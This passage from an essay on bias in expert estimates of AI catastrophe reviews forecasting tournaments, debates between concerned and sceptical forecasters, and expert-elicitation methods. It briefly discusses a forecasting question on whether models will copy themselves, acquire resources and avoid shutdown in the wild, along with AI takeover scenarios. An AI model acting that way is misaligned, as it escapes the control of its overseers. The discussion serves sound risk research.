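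But agreement among British government toxicologists also fell, from 50% to 35%, and they had no product to protect. Toxicologists also have a good scientific reason to doubt positive results from animal studies, because researchers give the animals very high doses. 86% of British toxicologists agreed that some cancers in these studies appear only because of those doses. People in industry do more product testing, so they may have seen more false alarms. Nobody checked the toxicologists' answers against later evidence on human cancer, so industry's scepticism could have been more accurate.

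The percentages also aren't adjusted for other differences between the groups. In Britain, women made up 38% of the academics who replied and 23% of the industry staff, and women were more likely to agree with the statement about cancer. That can't explain much of the ten-point gap between academics and industry. If women were 20 percentage points more likely to agree, their larger share among academics would account for about three of those points. On that statement, the Canadian and British gaps could each be due to chance in samples of this size, although it would be a coincidence for all three countries to show the same pattern.

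*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and waste. Scientists in universities and in state and local government saw greater risks than those in private laboratories, business consulting and federal organisations. Life scientists also saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, so universities might have looked more worried only because they employed more life scientists. However, the gap between employers remained when the analysis took field of research into account.

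Selection could still produce this result, even when physicists are compared only with other physicists. A physicist who thinks nuclear waste is dangerous may turn down a job at a private nuclear laboratory and stay at a university.

### Share analysts, whose advice can be checked

Financial analysts also face conflicts of interest, but investors soon learn how their recommendations turn out. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank called the underwriter arranges the sale, and its analysts later advise investors on whether to buy the shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared this advice with that of analysts at other banks for 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991.

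When analysts recommended shares that their own bank had underwritten, those shares returned over 50 percentage points less in two years than shares recommended by analysts at other banks, after an adjustment for company size. The underwriter's analysts should have had an advantage, because their bank investigated the company before the sale. If that advantage mattered most, the shares they recommended should have done better.

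This figure overstates what investors lost by following the advice, because the two years began when the company went public rather than when the analyst made the recommendation. Shares tended to fall in the month before an underwriter's recommendation and rise in the month before anyone else's, so analysts could already see part of the gap when they wrote their reports. Michaely and Womack conclude that the underwriters' picks also did worse after the recommendations.

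Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies. The clients' shares did worse at 12 of 14 banks, so bad analysts at a few banks don't explain the overall result. If being a client made no difference, at least 12 banks would show that pattern only about once in 150 times.

Some of the bias may have been sincere, since companies presumably prefer banks whose analysts think highly of them, and a bank will therefore tend to win the clients it overrates. There is also evidence that employers put pressure on analysts. An internal memo from the bank Morgan Stanley, which the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1992, proposed a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Analysts who helped bring in such business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as other analysts'.

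Investors seem to have known about the conflict but underestimated it. Share prices rose by an average of 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst recommended buying and 4.4% when another analyst did, but the later returns justified a larger gap. People who hear that an AI expert has a stake might also discount the expert's estimate too little, or they might discount it too much.

### Scientists who campaign

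A climate scientist who campaigns for a carbon tax may lose the public's trust. An experiment could measure this by showing people the scientist's statements with and without the call for a tax, but it wouldn't show whether campaigning makes the scientist's predictions less accurate. To learn that, researchers would need to check predictions of warming against the temperatures that followed, and see whether scientists who campaign did worse than those who don't. None of the studies of toxicologists or nuclear scientists makes this kind of comparison.

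In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) surveyed scientists in a campaign group, comparing 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists' Action Network with 872 staff of US national laboratories. All had a master's degree or doctorate. The Union has been prominent in American debates about nuclear safety since 1969, while the laboratories work on nuclear energy and weapons.

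The survey asked how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer. Respondents could choose a threshold model, in which doses below some level do little harm, a linear model, in which harm is proportional to dose, or a model in which small doses do disproportionate harm. The threshold model was the most common answer in both groups, chosen by 70% of laboratory staff and 48% of the Union's members. Critics of either group would predict a gap in this direction. But the members' beliefs don't seem to have simply followed their cause, since their most common answer was the model most favourable to nuclear power.

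Barke and colleagues then asked which model the government should assume when it sets safety standards. Many scientists added a margin of safety by choosing a more cautious model than the one they thought most likely to be correct. Members of the Union, the campaign group, were about as likely to do this (50%) as laboratory staff (53%). Scientists in both groups could therefore separate what they believed from what they wanted the government to do.

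In 2005 a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that evidence for the linear model had become stronger, although uncertainties remained. That counts equally against the answer laboratory staff favoured and the most alarming answer, so it doesn't show which group had better judgement. Many members of the Action Network may also do little campaigning. Barke and colleagues think such differences between organisations probably come from selection, peer influence and perhaps the organisations' interests.

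### Which conditions hold for AI

Murrie's experts knew which answer would suit the side that hired them. Employees of groups that campaign for more concern about AI risk and lobbyists who argue that the risk is exaggerated are in a similar position. It is less clear which answer an AI company wants from its staff. If AI builders resembled toxicologists, they would give lower estimates than academics, but Grace and colleagues found no such gap between academics and their broadly defined industry group.

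Estimates of AI catastrophe clearly meet the condition that the criteria are vague. Experts have no tool like the Static-99R for making them, and they disagree about which evidence is relevant. They can also choose which event to estimate and by what deadline, much as forensic evaluators choose a comparison group and a time period.

Experts on AI catastrophe also get no feedback on their estimates, but these studies provide little evidence that slow feedback makes bias worse, because none of them varied how soon people learned the outcome. The share analysts had a public record within two years and still favoured their banks' clients, which suggests that quick feedback is not enough to prevent bias when an employer rewards something other than accuracy.

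The forensic results allow for a larger effect on AI estimates than the debating experiments did. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' median estimate of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 38% of them gave 10% or more. If the logarithms of their odds follow a bell curve, one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 12. A shift as large as the PCL-R differences, which were 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations (*d*), would then multiply the odds by about four to eight and raise an estimate of 5% to between 17% and 30%. That range includes the 25% median from the Summit on Existential Security.

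However, *d* measures the distance between two opposing sides. If each side moved equally far from neutral, joining one would move someone from 5% to only about 10–13%. Even that may be too high, because the calculation treats all disagreement among AI researchers as potential bias. The forensic experts all read the same files, but AI researchers disagree partly because they have seen different evidence.

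## Do campaigners or builders have a worse forecasting record?

No published forecasting record shows that people who campaign on AI risk or build AI are less accurate than other experts. But the records mostly cover how fast AI improves, and few separate campaigners or builders from anyone else.

Research on political forecasting gives some reason to expect prominent campaigners to forecast badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that simple rules which extended recent trends were more accurate than these experts. Experts whom the media often consulted tended to be more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. "Hedgehogs", who explain events with one big theory, were less accurate than "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and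 hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

Some AI campaigners are famous and argue from one big theory, but the same is true of some people who dismiss the danger, and the heads of AI companies are more famous than either group. Tetlock compared experts by their style of thinking, not by whether they campaigned. Fame may not make people overconfident, since journalists may prefer to call people who already make bold predictions.

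### The 2022 tournament

The largest test of forecasters who also gave estimates of AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They forecast first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

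The table gives the median estimates that Hadshar published with the institute. Here, an AI catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction means AI reduces the human population below 5,000.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
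| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimates for 2100 were nearly six times as high as the superforecasters' for AI catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction from AI. People often misquote the latter estimates as 6% and 1%, which are the medians for extinction from any cause. The 6% also comes from experts on all the threats, not only AI. Even Ezra Karger, who led the research, gave both numbers as AI figures in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

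About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement, so the expert group probably included more people already committed to the cause, though attending a meetup isn't campaigning. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

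### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions in its existential risk forecasting tournament. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

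Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four outcomes that happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
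| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four outcomes followed from the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly, and someone who foresaw it would have done well on every question. Together, the outcomes therefore favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a ratio closer to that from any single question, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the outcomes were independent.

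The experts lost their advantage on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Experts also predicted almost twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups predicted far too much. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

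As in Tetlock's earlier research, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow trends, which continued. People who expect little to change tend to score well on such questions, but their scores don't show how they would do in a period when something extreme happens.

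### What a zero correlation can show

The institute also checked whether participants with more accurate short-run forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero.

This is evidence against the idea that people who give high estimates are simply careless forecasters. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.15, so a strong relationship would have shown up.

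A moderate correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates could have gone undetected, because a score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. If luck accounts for 70% of the variation in scores, and the true correlation is −0.25 (better forecasters are somewhat less worried), the expected correlation in the data would be about −0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. For the 30 or so AI experts alone, the margin of error would be about 0.36, so a correlation would generally have to be strong to stand out.

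The correlation also combines different subjects. If worried participants were better at forecasting AI and worse at forecasting climate technology, the two differences could cancel out. The institute also compared participants by their risk estimates, not by whether they campaigned or worked for an AI company, so a campaigner and an academic who both give 12% count the same, even if only one of them is biased.

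One other result seems to favour the less worried participants. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' answers. The fifth of AI experts who did best at this, only five people, gave a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Someone who assumes that others think as they do will also score well if their estimate is close to the typical one, so the scores may reflect ordinary opinions more than good judgement.

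### A worried crowd's forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people, who were much more worried about AI than the average AI researcher, to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than humans would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, about twice the share in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers.

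| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
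| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were nearly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. If forecasters this worried about AI also tended to exaggerate what it can do, most of their benchmark forecasts should have been too high. They did overestimate how much the public would care about AI, perhaps because people who think about it a lot expect others to do the same.

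They were also fairly well calibrated. Some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about 77% of the 906 valid ranges did. They did worst on revenue, where 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. Their mean scores were −0.014 and 0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI didn't compare accuracy by risk estimate or by employer. Expected timing is a poor substitute for either, since it was only weakly related to risk estimates among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. The forecasting survey asked participants about risk, so its organisers could compare accuracy by risk estimate using data they already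 have.

Some campaigners did very well. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publicly warns about rapid AI development, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 ranked forecasters, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. If the rankings were pure luck, three people chosen in advance would all finish in the top tenth about once in a thousand tries. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network finished 14th.

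The group isn't an independent source, since one of its members, Eli Lifland, chose the scoring method and decided how each question had turned out. The published ranks also leave out staff who kept their names private, including Lifland. Still, as critics would expect, each of the three did worst, relative to other forecasters, on a question where he predicted more progress than happened. They made up for it on other questions, for example by expecting more progress on Cybench and less public concern than most forecasters did.

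### Company leaders and the expert panel

Heads of AI companies have predicted much faster AI progress than most experts have. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that company leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, while most of its panellists rejected such early dates.

Several leaders' predictions have already failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions and uses AI models to help check the verdicts. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of them and marked four as wrong:

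- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training as radiologists.

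The one successful forecast came from a campaigner, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

A score of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate builders are in general. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and the first to come due are those with early deadlines, which tend to be the boldest. It also grades every prediction as right or wrong, ignoring how confident the person was. Yudkowsky could sensibly have bet on an outcome he thought unlikely if the odds were good. The site judged Hinton's prediction by the number of radiologists, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, but his claim was partly about how well machines would read scans. Amodei's prediction was too early, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

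The expert panel has made the opposite mistake, underestimating AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

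The panel did slightly better the following spring. In April and May 2026, it forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

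The panel's medians also hide wide disagreement. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, so some panellists may prove much more accurate than the median.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panellists raised their forecasts of AI's importance by 2040. On a ten-level scale, experts' forecasts rose by an average of 0.20 levels and superforecasters' by 0.39. Company leaders' general expectation of rapid progress has therefore held up better than the panel's 2025 medians, although several of the leaders' specific dates have not.

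These early results from the panel are for experts as a whole, so they don't show whether its industry members were more accurate than its academics. The difference is unlikely to be large, because the professions mostly gave similar forecasts. Chief executives, who have more to gain from bold public predictions, may differ from their ordinary staff.

### Progress and harm

Accuracy about AI progress doesn't measure accuracy about harm, which also depends on whether people can control the systems and how governments respond.

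The 2022 tournament gives an idea of how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed about AI progress. Hadshar reports that participants in a follow-up survey estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to fully replace human labour, or to transform the economy as profoundly, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% for AI extinction without the assumption, and the AI experts' was 6%, up from 2%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Even if the experts turn out to be right about the pace of AI, most of the gap will still need another explanation.

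Few scored forecasts concern harm itself, and their results are mixed. AI Digest's participants gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models in cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the worried forecasters underestimated the third risk, though a rating describes what a model could help someone do, not damage that anyone has suffered.

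Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, is a campaigner with a longer record and clearer overestimates. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he published a detailed story of how AI would develop up to 2026. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that its technical predictions mostly came true, including chatbots that reason in written notes and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. Its political and cultural predictions mostly failed. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda and AI that could shift people's political views, and has since said he was wrong about the extent of both.

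The errors in that story matter more than its successes for estimates of catastrophe, because they concern the harm AI would cause once it became capable. But they come from one person's predictions about persuasion and propaganda, and nobody has scored comparable predictions by builders or by campaigners who think the danger is exaggerated.

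## Does structured argument between the two sides close the gap?

Structured argument has narrowed the gap only slightly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were worried about AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics to work through their disagreement. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12% (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

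If the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long and fair exchange should have brought them much closer. If they still disagree afterward, the remaining explanations include motive, different standards of evidence and different starting assumptions.

Honest people can disagree indefinitely because they started from different assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree if they started from identical probabilities. Real people rarely start from identical probabilities. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both accept that a new finding is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. They should move to 0.3% and 50%, which doubles the gap between them even though both have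 reasoned correctly.

### The 2022 tournament

In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts had also barely changed each other's minds in four months. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Those people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

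Both findings have innocent explanations too. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and high ones for later. People who talk mostly to worried colleagues will overestimate how worried everyone else is, even if they have no motive to.

Critics of the tournament thought participants had never properly considered the arguments. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them hadn't previously encountered the case that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months discussing it alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb it. Damien Laird wrote that people posted fewer comments as the tournament went on. The 2023 project was partly a test of these complaints.

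### Eight weeks of argument

All 11 sceptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The organisers found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and then through a wider search.

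Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. Sceptics also read essays making the case for AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. This was a far more serious attempt to explain the arguments to sceptics than the short passages in Field's experiment.

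| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed the change to the policy response to AI, because GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the estimates would have moved without any debate.

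The sceptics' estimates stayed steady partly because of how the organisers chose the group. They excluded from this group anyone whom the 2022 tournament had persuaded to go above 1%, so the remaining sceptics had already heard months of argument without going above that level.

### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side, and the two groups' answers largely matched. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants attributed the same three points to them. Sceptics, in turn, correctly reported the concerned group's views that progress is fast and that controlling advanced AI is technically difficult.

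The concerned group's summary of the sceptics' case had no separate entry for two points the sceptics made, that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous and that there is little evidence AI would want to harm people. The sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's list, that survival would require many things to go right.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because they themselves judged how well the lists matched. A stricter test would be to mix the concerned group's summaries of the sceptical view with summaries written by sceptics, and check whether other sceptics could tell them apart. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

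### What a crux is worth

The organisers also asked participants to find cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's long-run estimate. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was whether METR (a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The table shows the answers of a typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

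| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To work out how far the pair should expect to disagree afterwards, the researchers combined their two forecasts of a yes into a single probability of 22.2%, using the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. (The published figure is 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, apparently because the researchers took the percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

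Such a finding by 2030 would widen the gap between the two in percentage points. The gap is still expected to narrow, because Yael would be somewhat reassured if 2030 passed without one. Even if Blake's 15% estimate were right, the expected gap would be 20.9 points.

This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Riley, a concerned participant, put the chance of a yes at 55%, while Flint, a sceptic, put it at 1%. Learning the answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement. For the groups as a whole, however, Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single near-term question could explain only 5–10% of the gap. They didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, so a combination of cruxes might explain more.

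A sceptic's low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect a crux to raise it. The average of someone's possible future estimates has to equal their present one, so a sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%. A sceptic who expects a crux to change their estimate only slightly is therefore not showing a closed mind.

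The answers were unstable. The organisers asked participants how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said 37%. The median was 17% on a version of the question that they were asked to spend an hour on. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic way of finding cruxes, drawing 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

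For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said it would not change their own estimates. Participants who would follow their peers could be conforming, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

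### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would keep surviving alongside something more intelligent, given how many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

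One participant observed that sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list what must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the sceptics' method puts the chance of extinction at about 3% and the other method puts it at about 97%.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who has the burden of proof. One said that sceptics can appeal to the historical record, while anyone predicting a break with it needs a longer argument to explain why the future will differ. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned side's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too. That reader also thought the concerned side had more reason to be biased, because AI safety researchers are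 among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

The superforecasters' record is a weaker reason to trust them over the experts than it seems, because they did no better overall than the experts on the tournament questions resolved by 2025. They may also have a stake in the dispute, because their reputation rests on methods that the concerned group considers unsuited to AI.

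### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides were much closer on whether AI will eventually go badly. The sceptics' median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group's was 88%. The organisers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life miserable (below 4 out of 10 on a scale of wellbeing).

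| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

Part of this agreement comes from counting a wider set of outcomes. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of outcomes by then, it was less than five times as high. Lengthening the period removed most of the remaining gap. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

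The two sides' similar estimates of 30% and 40% may reflect shared ignorance, since nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead. But the similarity makes it hard to describe the sceptics as determined to deny the danger. One sceptic called a 1% risk high, and another said a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Motive or starting point

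Rosenberg and colleagues include motivated reasoning among the possible reasons the two sides did not converge, along with training, personality and worldviews that are hard to put into words. Their results are consistent with any of these. In six of the 11 cases, concerned participants lowered their estimates, which people determined to warn others about AI might have resisted doing. But in three of those six, they did so because the world seemed to be heeding such warnings, a reason campaigners would readily accept.

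Evidence from the 2022 tournament suggests that the two sides differ in general outlook. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares how the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried rated a kind of catastrophe that seems unrelated to AI. The first group gave it a 0.14% chance by 2100 and the second 0.01%. A wish to promote concern about AI wouldn't explain that difference, although a wish to promote concern about catastrophes in general might.

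*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes what prominent AI optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast. It traces their disagreement mainly to forecasts and assumptions about cause and effect, and less to moral values. That also suggests the disagreement is honest, but people's stated reasons may not be the ones that formed their opinions.

Scientists who disagree about other subjects also commonly fail to converge. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scientists who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated, but scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

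The 2023 project can't show how campaigning affects estimates, because its organisers chose the groups for their opinions and didn't vary who campaigned. The concerned participants mostly worked on AI risk or close to it, and they also differed from the sceptics in training, social circle and the kind of evidence they preferred. To isolate the effect of campaigning, organisers could recruit campaigners and non-campaigners who start with the same estimate and give them the same opposing arguments. If the campaigners consistently changed their estimates less, different starting estimates couldn't be the reason.

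## How do seed questions and performance weighting work, and do they improve judgements?

When experts still disagree after debate, an analyst can test them and give more influence to those who do well. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988 and named after classical hypothesis testing. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* (2018) that analysts have used it in more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects including volcanoes, air safety and food-borne disease. The method ignores experts' motives and employers, and reduces their influence only if their answers to test questions are wrong or too vague to be useful.

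### What the experts answer

Experts answer the target questions, which the study is meant to answer, along with about ten seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The seed questions should come from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people, and their scores on them don't predict how well they do on questions in their own field.

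Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seed questions that cover the same subject as the target question and whose answers will be published shortly after the study. For example, a panel meeting in November 2019 to predict European vaccination rates in 2030 could also estimate figures due in a World Health Organization report that December. If there are no such figures, analysts base the seed questions on unpublished data or a related subject. In a study of a parasite that had only recently appeared in one species of oyster, analysts asked experts about the same parasite in another species.

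For each question, experts give three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. If an expert answers 20, 30 and 50 tonnes to a question about next year's fish catch, they think there is a 5% chance the catch will be below 20 tonnes, a 50% chance it will be below 30, and a 95% chance it will be below 50. They are therefore 90% sure it will be between 20 and 50 tonnes.

This format suits quantities such as costs and temperatures. Hanea and Nane note that there is a version for yes-or-no events, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it. A p(doom) is the probability of a yes-or-no event, so the model's record doesn't directly apply to it.

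### From answers to weights

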